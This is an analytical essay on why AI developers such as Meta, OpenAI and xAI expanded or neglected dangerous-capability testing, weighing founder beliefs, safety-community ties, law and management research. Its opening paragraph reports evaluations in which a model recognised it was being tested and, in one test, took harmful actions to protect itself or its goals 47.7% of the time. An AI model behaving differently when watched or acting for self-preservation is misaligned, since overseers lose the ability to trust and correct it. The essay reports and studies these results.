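Meta also published unfavourable results about the model. Of the models Apollo Research had examined, Muse Spark most often recognised that it was being tested. Meta then investigated and found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. In a test of how readily models take harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Gray Swan and an outside team of human attackers also tried to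 get round the model's defences. A company that tested only for show would probably have published less of this.

Several other things changed at Meta in the same period:

- Muse Spark is a closed model, so users can't download its weights, as they could with Llama.
- It is much more capable than Llama 3. Meta expected it to exceed all its earlier models in the skills that the framework covers.
- California's law on catastrophic AI risk came into force in January 2026, and deadlines in the European Union were approaching.
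- Zuckerberg remained in control, but his own tone had changed a little. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Meta could release Muse Spark, a closed-weight model, despite its "high" risk rating because it had added safeguards. If the weights had been open, anyone who downloaded the model could have removed most of those safeguards, so the same rating could have stopped the release. A bad test result was therefore less of an obstacle for Meta in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, and companies are more willing to look for problems they can fix. Closed weights also let Meta do less testing. It didn't test what malicious users could do by retraining the model, and it postponed a full assessment of entirely new biological weapons because only Meta's own products use Muse Spark.

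California law could explain much of the rest. It counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. Meta's new framework covers both loss of control and in-house use. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), in which Meta announced the framework, gave more advanced models as the reason for it and mentioned neither the law nor the company's new leadership, though few companies would volunteer either reason.

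But the law also applies to xAI, which published a small fraction of what Meta did. So the law probably set a minimum, and something inside Meta led it to publish much more. The reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to risk after its leadership changed. The new framework also gives Wang, the chief AI officer, direct authority over risk ratings and releases.

Neither founder ideology nor ties to the existential-risk community predicts that Meta would start testing in 2023, since Zuckerberg was dismissive of the risk and the company had almost no such ties. The beliefs and contacts of the person running AI at Meta fit the 2026 expansion of testing well, though the law and closed weights also help explain it. If only the controlling founder's convictions count, founder ideology can explain the expansion only if Zuckerberg changed his mind more than he has said.

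### OpenAI: fewer ties under the same chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had sat on the board of an effective altruism charity. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, also lost his seat.

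A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the directors' motives, OpenAI lost the ties that came closest to providing power over its chief executive.

More ties ended in 2024. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, another co-founder, joined Anthropic that August. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in October.

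If Leike was right, the departures were partly a result of declining attention to safety, so an analyst couldn't treat them as the cause of any later decline in testing. But his complaint was mostly about long-term research and priorities, and a separate team tested for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had announced that team in October 2023, three weeks before the board crisis.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. It rated models for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. A revision in April 2025 dropped persuasion from the risks that OpenAI formally tracks and added a provision letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers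 criticised that provision because, if every developer's caution depends on its competitors' caution, none is obliged to be careful.

OpenAI also showed signs of haste. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some of its testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient. That month it released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying the model didn't advance the frontier.

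Yet by 2026 OpenAI's testing was as good as any other developer's. The institute ranked it first for risk assessment, just ahead of Anthropic, and two reviewers called its tests the broadest. OpenAI had also begun acting on the results. In July 2025 it treated a product as "High" risk for biology for the first time, as a precaution, and added safeguards before release. The reviewers objected, however, that OpenAI paid some of its outside testers.

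OpenAI lost two directors, a well-known safety team and several senior researchers, yet its testing became broader, which fits poorly with a simple version of the ties explanation. The broader testing also fits poorly with the founder-ideology explanation if Altman's softer public tone reflects a real loss of worry, since OpenAI's testing should then have weakened. The growing capability of its models fits the change best. A company whose products might help somebody make a biological weapon has reasons to test for this that are unrelated to extinction, including lawsuits, government customers and staff who would otherwise resign.

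The ties explanation can recover some ground, because OpenAI kept many of its ties:

- Apollo Research and SecureBio still tested its models.
- Researchers sympathetic to the community still worked there, as the signatures on the July 2026 open letter suggest.
- Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who studies AI safety, joined the board in August 2024 and chairs its safety committee.

OpenAI's surviving ties were mostly to people who measure risk, while the ties it lost were mostly to people who might have stopped a release or redirected its research. This fits the changes in its safety work fairly well, since its measurements improved and its promises of restraint weakened. Counting all ties equally would miss this difference.

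A testing programme can also continue after the ties that led to it are gone. By 2024 OpenAI had a testing team, published rules and customers who expected model cards, so losing its safety-minded directors would probably not have ended testing, even if people like them had been essential to starting it. OpenAI's history after 2023 is therefore better evidence about what sustains testing than about what starts it.

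In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new kind of tie: it would let in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer. The newsletter writer Zvi called them only "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* and, two weeks later in *AI #197*, described the arrangement as "at least some form" of embedding. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer to do the same. Anthropic's offer thus prompted a tie that neither Altman's beliefs nor OpenAI's earlier contacts would have predicted on their own.

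### xAI: safety staff leave and the founder stays

xAI's public safety record begins in February 2025 with a draft risk framework. The company finished the framework that August, a month after releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and published the missing card at about the same time. A card for Grok 4.1 followed in November.

At least one tie to the community affected what xAI measured. For loss of control, xAI's framework relied largely on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and required the model to lie less than half the time. The Center for AI Safety helped create MASK, and the center's director, Hendrycks, advises xAI. The limit is generous compared with the 89.1% honesty rate that Meta measured for Muse Spark on the same test, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 44.1% and would apparently have failed xAI's requirement.

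Devin Kim, a former engineer, has given the most detailed account of what was happening inside xAI. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In a lawsuit he filed in June 2026, he says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety would lead the company to break laws on matters ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says Elon Musk expected xAI to set up proper safety testing, but Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, ignored those instructions. He also says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

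No court has tested these claims, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to them. If they are true, they show that a founder's beliefs can fail to determine how a company tests its models. Musk controlled the company, and by Kim's account he wanted testing but a deputy was able to block it. Kim is suing Musk's companies, so he had little reason to flatter Musk, although arguing that Ba defied company policy may also help his case.

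Other former employees blame Musk himself. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one of them told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Both accounts may be accurate, since Musk could want tests for biological weapons and still dislike a chatbot that refuses to discuss sex or politics. But because the accounts differ, outsiders don't know whether xAI's testing was weak because of Musk or despite him.

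Ba, who led both research and safety, left xAI in February 2026. By then, six of the twelve original founders had gone, including Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Babuschkin and Wu were the only founders known to have signed the 2023 statement on extinction. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026).

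Safety was probably a minor reason for most of the departures from xAI. Musk attributed some of them to a restructuring "to improve speed of execution". SpaceX had just bought xAI, and The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands for better models. Musk said in March that xAI was "not built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it. So xAI lost safety staff around the same time that it was taken over, lost nearly all its senior staff and was trying to catch up with competitors, and any of these could have disrupted testing.

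There is also less change in xAI's testing to explain than the headlines suggest. On risk assessment alone, xAI ranked joint fifth in December 2025 and fifth in July 2026. It fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's overall ranking over the same period, as Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba overtook it, but Z.ai and Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, below xAI's D-.

xAI's risk assessment grade fell from D to D-, or 0.3 points. The institute averages the grades of seven reviewers, so a drop of that size could come from just two of them grading xAI one letter lower.

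Most of the overall fall probably reflects harm that Grok has already done. The institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and reviewers criticised the company because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Virginia and Oregon sued over these images in November 2026, a month after SpaceX renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX*. New Mexico sued about a week later, alleging that the company ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, according to The AZB's *Grok Lawsuit New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI*.

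The company denies that it neglected the problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* quotes its statement that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Musk said in January that he wasn't aware of any such images of minors. These denials concern sexual images, not Kim's claims about testing. But the lawsuits suggest that xAI's leaders tolerated weak safeguards in general, which would make weak testing for rarer dangers less surprising.

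If Musk's worry drove testing, xAI should have tested a lot throughout, but it never did. If ties drove it, testing should have grown while Kim worked there and shrunk after the departures. Both changes went in that direction, since the first framework and model cards appeared during his time and the grade dipped afterwards. But the November 2025 card came out after his dismissal, and the dip is too small to be strong evidence. If only stronger models and new laws mattered, testing should have risen by mid-2026, but the institute found no sign that it had.

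If Ba was the obstacle, as Kim's account suggests, testing should have improved after he left in February. The institute had received no evidence of improvement by 3 June, but four months during a corporate takeover is not a fair test. A full risk assessment of one of the newer Grok models would be better evidence, because Musk now has no co-founder left to overrule him.

Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety in June 2026, shortly before he sued. An analyst who counted xAI's connections to the community without checking dates might record this as a new tie, but it exists because xAI dismissed him.

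### Compulsory auditors

Axios saw the companies' weakened pledges as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. Since October, the US government has begun to replace them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

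The deadline allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than any of the three companies' histories, because the government chose the date and it applies to every American developer at once. If founder ideology or ties were holding back testing at xAI, its published testing should rise sharply in 2027 even if Musk and his staff don't change, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's should barely change. Mistral and the Chinese developers, assuming the order doesn't apply to them, would show how much testing would have grown without the order.

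Analysts should decide in advance how to count auditors when measuring a company's ties to the AI safety community. Few organisations know how to examine a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and several of those that do, such as METR and Apollo Research, came out of that community. By January every American developer may have a formal tie to it, including those whose founders would never have chosen one. Which auditors each company picked and how much access it gave them will be more informative than whether it has a tie.

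## Research on other industries: leaders, incentives and company practice

A sample of nine AI developers is too small to show how much leaders usually affect what companies do. Economists and management researchers have studied this in samples of hundreds or thousands of companies, and their estimates give some idea of how strongly a founder's beliefs could affect testing. Other researchers have studied whether people's beliefs follow their interests. If they do, a company may partly shape its founder's beliefs.

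In 1984 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed that organisations partly reflect their top managers, an idea called upper echelons theory. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, describe the main objection, that inertia and pressure to resemble other companies stop chief executives from doing what they want. Other researchers take a middle position, that leaders matter in proportion to how much freedom they have.

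### Executives who change companies

If a company borrows heavily while a particular executive works there, the cause could be the executive or the company. If the executive moves to a second company and that company starts to borrow heavily too, the executive is the more likely cause. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) applied this reasoning to just over 500 top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. The data covered about 600 companies from 1969 to 1999.

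Managers' identities helped explain company policy, even after adjusting for fixed differences between companies. Including them raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average, with gains of about 11 points each for acquisitions and diversification but only two for debt. Executives associated with one percent more debt at their first company were associated with about half a percent more at their second.

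Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the policies changed before the executives arrived. When they repeated the analysis as if each executive had joined the second company three years earlier, the link between policies at the two companies almost disappeared. So most of the change came after the executive's arrival.

This still doesn't show that the executives caused the changes, because companies don't hire executives at random. A board that wants to make acquisitions may hire somebody known for them. For that reason, Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating a causal effect. Wernicke and colleagues add that studies of this type have few observations for each leader, so some significant results may be statistical artefacts. Researchers have continued to use the approach, however. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, followed executives between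 companies and found that they help explain how exposed a company is to market-wide risks.

The method has a bigger problem with founders, because nobody can separate a manager's effect from the company's if the manager never leaves during the study period. Mark Zuckerberg has always run Meta, so data on Meta alone can't show which of its lasting features are due to him, however many years the data cover.

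The results also suggest that analysts should pay attention to executives just below the top. For acquisitions and diversification, most of the gain from adding executives besides CEOs and CFOs came from division heads and chief operating officers. This makes it more plausible that a deputy such as Alexandr Wang at Meta or Jimmy Ba at xAI could affect safety testing under a controlling founder.

### Political beliefs and social responsibility

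Corporate social responsibility is much closer to safety testing than debt or acquisitions are, because it covers things a company does for people other than its shareholders that the law doesn't require. Until recently, dangerous capability testing fitted that description almost everywhere.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, measured the politics of 249 chief executives from their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Companies run by liberals improved their social responsibility more than those run by conservatives, and the link was stronger when the chief executive had more power. Liberals also kept up their efforts when recent financial results were poor, while conservatives, described in the study as "fair weather supporters" (quoted in Social Science Space, 2013), cut back.

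This study measures belief by donations, which have two advantages over the statements available for AI leaders. They cost money, and they were made before the leader took the job, so the job can't have caused them. The closest equivalent for an AI founder is something like Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. But a board could choose a liberal leader because it has already decided to spend more on social responsibility. Wernicke and colleagues report that several studies have looked for this kind of selection and found no evidence of it.

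Later research on chief executives' political ideology has mixed results. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covers 751 American chief executives and links liberal ones to more responsible and less irresponsible corporate conduct. Some other studies have found that a chief executive's politics don't predict corporate social responsibility.

The distinction between fair-weather and unconditional support could help explain xAI's approach to testing. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, and xAI has been trying to catch up for most of its existence. He may be a fair-weather supporter of testing, sincerely worried but unwilling to spend much on tests while his company is behind. Researchers who measured founder ideology only by worry would miss this distinction.

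In this research, as at AI companies, employees' views are a competing explanation for company practice. *Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017) measured the politics of Fortune 500 companies from their employees' donations and found that these also predicted improvements in social responsibility. The link appeared stronger where such efforts were rare in the industry and where the company depended heavily on skilled people, both of which are true of AI developers. It was also stronger where the chief executive had spent a long time at the company, perhaps because long-serving executives share their staff's outlook.

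Leaders may also influence colleagues without hiring or firing anyone. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or socialization*, studied 823 American companies over 21 years and attributed changes in executives' politics mainly to personal influence among colleagues, not to formal power. The views of an AI founder or a respected safety researcher could spread this way.

### How large the effect of leaders is

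Chief executives are estimated to account for about 7% to 30% of the variation in companies' social responsibility, depending on the method. Wernicke and colleagues applied several methods to the same ratings of American companies. The ratings count good practices and subtract problems.

| Method | Chief executives | Companies | Share of variation due to chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only those who ran two or more companies | 48 | 92 | 6.8% |
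| Credit companies with their average record first, then chief executives | 1,935 | 793 | 12.7% |
| Follow the movers and compare them with others who ran the same companies | 159 | 92 | 15.3% |
| Estimate company and chief executive effects together | 1,935 | 793 | 22.3% |
| Compare each chief executive with the predecessor | 1,199 | 819 | 29.8% |

The estimated effect of a chief executive depends heavily on the comparison used. Suppose a company scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third, for an average of 9. The second chief executive's estimated effect is 1 point compared with the average, but 5 points compared with her predecessor.

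Wernicke and colleagues prefer the comparison with the predecessor, because nobody should judge a leader against people who came later. But it can overstate a leader's influence, because a new chief executive gets the credit if the company was already improving. The method adjusts for changes across the economy and industry, but not for a company's own trend. A leader's true influence is probably somewhere between the extremes.

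These percentages can replace the made-up numbers in the example of 200 imaginary developers. In that example, half of the founders were worried, and worried founders tested 80% of the time while others tested 20% of the time. Founders' worry therefore explained 36% of the variation in testing, the square of the 0.6 difference between the two rates. If worry explained 29.8%, the rates would be about 77% and 23%. If it explained 6.8%, they would be 63% and 37%.

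If worry were linked to ties just as strongly, it would create a false gap of about 30 points in the first case and 7 in the second, compared with 36 in the example. Even with a 30-point gap, worried founders would be only 3.4 times as likely to test, slightly below the example's E-value of 3.67. These percentages also cover everything about a chief executive, including skill, energy and taste for risk, so the share due to worry about extinction alone should be smaller.

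Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that founders' beliefs could explain a moderate gap in testing, but probably not a very large one by themselves. Anyone who attributes a very large gap to founder ideology alone would have to argue that AI founders have unusual influence.

Of the six rating categories, "product" is the closest to testing a product for danger. Chief executives explained a similar share of the variation in all six (21% to 28%). They explained the least variation in the total count of problems (21.2%), where industry explained 13.5%, compared with 4.1% for the overall score. This favours the founder-ideology explanation if publishing tests is mainly a voluntary good practice, but if failing to test is more like a safety violation, what competitors do may matter more than the founder.

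### When a chief executive leaves by accident

Boards often replace a chief executive when they change the company's direction, so the new leader gets credit for the board's decision. Economists can avoid this problem by studying unplanned departures.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) cast doubt on the idea that leaders impose their personal style on companies. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 American companies between 1990 and 2007 and examined chief executives who left because of death, poor health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement. The companies' growth, investment, debt and profits changed no more than usual after these departures. The published version found unusually large changes after other departures, where the board may have wanted a change.

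Those changes were larger where the company could probably choose from more candidates. Fee and colleagues think this means that leaders do have styles, and that boards pick the style they want. They also found that executives don't carry a style from one employer to the next, and they criticise the standard statistical test for such styles. Both points conflict with Bertrand and Schoar's findings.

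Accidental departures don't settle the question either, because the board still chooses the successor. After a sudden death, it may look for somebody who will carry on as before, and policies would then stay the same even if leaders had a lot of influence. The study's results show that companies are good at maintaining their direction, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if somebody with very different beliefs took over.

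Wernicke and colleagues repeated their analysis for 359 unplanned changes of chief executive, using Fee and colleagues' data on departures. Chief executives accounted for 26.9% of the variation in social responsibility, almost the same share as in the full sample. This suggests that boards' choices of chief executive don't explain much of the result. However, Wernicke and colleagues didn't test whether social responsibility changed more after these departures than it would have anyway. A rising or falling trend at a company would still add to the chief executives' share.

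The two studies may also differ because they measured different outcomes. A company's debt and investment depend heavily on its markets and lenders, while its leaders can fairly easily increase charitable projects or publish a safety report. Leaders can also increase testing fairly easily, at least until it delays a product.

### Hiring a new head of AI

Fee and colleagues' warning applies here because an AI company that hires a new head of AI usually wants something to change. When Zuckerberg hired Wang in 2025, he may already have decided to build stronger models and keep their weights private, which would have called for more testing whoever ran the lab. Wang's arrival and the larger testing programme would then have a common cause, and an analyst who attributed the extra testing to Wang's beliefs would repeat the original mistake of crediting ties.

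The problem is smaller if Zuckerberg did not hire Wang for his views on risk, which seems likely. If Zuckerberg had wanted somebody to build a safety programme, the larger programme would be better evidence about him than about Wang.

A shortage of candidates can also make a new leader's views incidental to the hiring decision. Schoar and Zuo (2016), in *Does the market value CEO styles?*, point out that when some skills are scarce, not every company can hire the kind of leader it would prefer. Very few people can run a leading AI lab, so a company that finds one may have to accept someone more worried or less worried about safety than it would have chosen.

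Bertrand and Schoar's check on timing could also help. The result for Meta is mixed, since the company tested for weapons risks two years before Wang arrived but added loss of control to its framework only afterwards. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that even a change that follows the hire may not be due to the new leader, because a board might decide on a change and wait for the new person to carry it out. Evidence of what the company had planned before the hire, such as drafts of a safety framework or advertisements for testing staff, would be better.

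### Founders' early choices

A founder's influence may outlast their interest in the subject, or even their time at the company. In 1994 researchers at Stanford began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology companies in Silicon Valley. For *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), they interviewed people at 100 companies that were less than ten years old. They found that founders had "blueprints" for how to employ people, which shaped how the companies later managed their staff.

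According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, the project eventually covered 167 companies and identified five blueprints. The blueprints differed in what tied people to the company, how the company coordinated and controlled work, and what it looked for in new staff. A "star" company, for example, manages its staff more loosely than a "bureaucratic" one.

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) compared changing a company's blueprint with replacing a founder chief executive with an outsider. They looked at whether companies survived, whether they went public and how their valuations changed. They argue that changing the blueprint was more destabilising because the blueprint is more closely tied to a company's identity.

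If testing works like employment practices, an analyst should measure what founders believed when they started the company instead of what they say now. OpenAI's founders were worried about AI in 2015, and its testing grew even as Sam Altman's tone softened. An early commitment to safety that outlasted his worry would explain why testing kept growing. But that commitment could also have come from the community ties OpenAI had at its founding and outlasted those, so this example doesn't show whether beliefs or ties were responsible.

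The Stanford research covers employment rather than safety, in one region, mostly in the 1990s. Its companies were small, and none grew like the leading AI developers. Michael Hannan, one of the project's leaders, said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a looser model is dangerous (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). Some companies made the move under pressure from investors when money was short. A founder's early plans can therefore give way to commercial pressure even when the founder stays.

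Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, found that executives who started work during a recession had different careers and management styles from other executives. Because people don't choose to start work in a recession, this is good evidence that early experience shapes leaders. The finding also makes early contact with the AI safety community a more plausible cause of founders' beliefs, although most founders who had such contact chose it.

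### Founders who hold most of the votes

Some of this research suggests that leaders matter more at a founder-controlled AI company than at an ordinary one. Chin and colleagues found that power strengthened the link between a chief executive's politics and the company's conduct, and Zuckerberg and Musk have more power than almost any hired chief executive. No board selected them to carry out its plans, so Fee and colleagues' main objection doesn't apply to them, though it still applies to the people they hire.

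Dessein and Santos give another reason in *Managerial Style and Attention*, though their paper is a mathematical theory, not a test on real companies. In a complex environment, managers focus their limited attention on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different behaviour. A founder who knows a lot about biological weapons might notice signs that a model could help make one, while another founder might never check for them.

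The measured effect of giving leaders more latitude is fairly small. Wernicke and colleagues found that chief executives explained 32.7% of the variation in companies' social responsibility in industries that give leaders a lot of latitude, compared with 27.0% in industries that give them little. The gap was about the same when they compared chief executives who inherited plenty of spare cash and other short-term assets with those who inherited little. If majority control had a similar effect, founder ideology would still leave most of the variation in testing unexplained. But a founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss may have much more freedom than these measures of industry and finances capture.

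Wernicke and colleagues expect chief executives to matter less where regulation is heavy, and they left highly regulated industries out of their sample. Their estimates therefore apply better to the years when AI safety testing was voluntary than to a period when audits are compulsory. In such a period, founders' beliefs should have less effect on whether a company tests and more on what it does beyond the legal minimum.

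A belief about extinction is also unusual in a leader. Political ideology influences many everyday decisions, and researchers can measure it in hundreds of chief executives. A view about existential risk may affect only a few decisions but affect them very strongly. None of these studies measures anything like it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### Whether property changes beliefs

Founders' beliefs can be an independent cause of safety testing only if the company's interests didn't create them. This is hard to study in business leaders because people who favor markets also tend to accumulate property. *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) found a case in Argentina where luck decided who got property.

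In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it belonged to 13 private owners. The provincial government passed a law in 1984 to buy the land and give it to the families. Eight owners accepted the compensation and five went to court. One of the five later settled, and the other four cases were still open two decades later. Whether a family got legal title therefore depended on an owner's decision that had nothing to do with the family, even among families who had arrived together and lived side by side.

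A 2003 survey asked the families four questions about success, money, effort and trust. *Property Rights and Beliefs*, a 2004 draft, compares the answers of families who arrived before the owners made their decisions with those of the general population of Buenos Aires.

| Answer that favours markets | Without title | With title | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own | 32% | 44% | 44% |
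| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| Most people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

Owning the land changed the answers to three of the four questions by 12 to 18 percentage points. The difference on the fourth, about hard work, was not statistically significant. In the published version, an index of such beliefs was 20% higher among families with titles. The differences in the draft hardly changed after adjusting for income, education and the size of the house, so the families' beliefs probably didn't change just because they had become richer.

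Di Tella and colleagues can't say how land titles changed beliefs. Owners may have learned from their new experiences or adopted beliefs that suited their new position. The survey also recorded only stated beliefs, and only on very general subjects.

The study supports the idea that a large stake in AI could change a founder's beliefs about its dangers. But founders choose to start companies, whereas the families didn't choose whether to get a land title. Di Tella and colleagues expect a change in ownership to have little effect on the beliefs of someone who could have chosen it earlier. The closest parallel in AI may therefore be an employee whose shares unexpectedly become worth millions, or a founder whose company takes the lead after a rival fails. The study doesn't predict which beliefs a founder would adopt, since worry about AI may benefit a leading company and optimism may benefit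 one that is catching up.

### Sincere beliefs that suit the believer

People can sincerely believe what suits them, a possibility left out of the argument over whether AI leaders are sincere or strategic. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people judged the fair outcome of a dispute. In some of them, researchers randomly assigned people to be plaintiffs or defendants in the same case. People tended to see the outcome that favoured their side as the fair one, which made agreement less likely.

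The bias came from people giving more weight to the facts that helped them. The same thing happens outside the laboratory. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania compared local salaries with those in other districts, each side chose districts that favoured its own case. Di Tella and colleagues describe an older example in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched the same football match between their universities. The Princeton students saw Dartmouth commit two to three times as many fouls as Princeton, while the Dartmouth students saw the two teams commit the same number.

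An AI founder could read the evidence on biological weapons in the same way. One who plans to release model weights may notice the studies that found no benefit to attackers, one who sells access to a closed model may notice the studies that did find one, and neither would be lying. The fairness experiments involved judgements about money, though, and a founder's views on extinction may be older and more firmly held than those judgements.

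If interests shape sincere beliefs, commercial position could be the confounder. Trailing competitors might give a founder a motive to doubt the danger, avoid people who worry about it and spend little on tests. The founder's belief would be sincere and might affect the testing, but it would only pass on the effect of the company's position. Replacing the founder with somebody more worried would then change the testing less than expected, because the new person would face the same incentives.

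Babcock and Loewenstein also report that correcting people's bias can reduce the number of failed negotiations. The bias depends on having a side, which is another reason to give more weight to what founders said before they had a company, even if their later statements are sincere.
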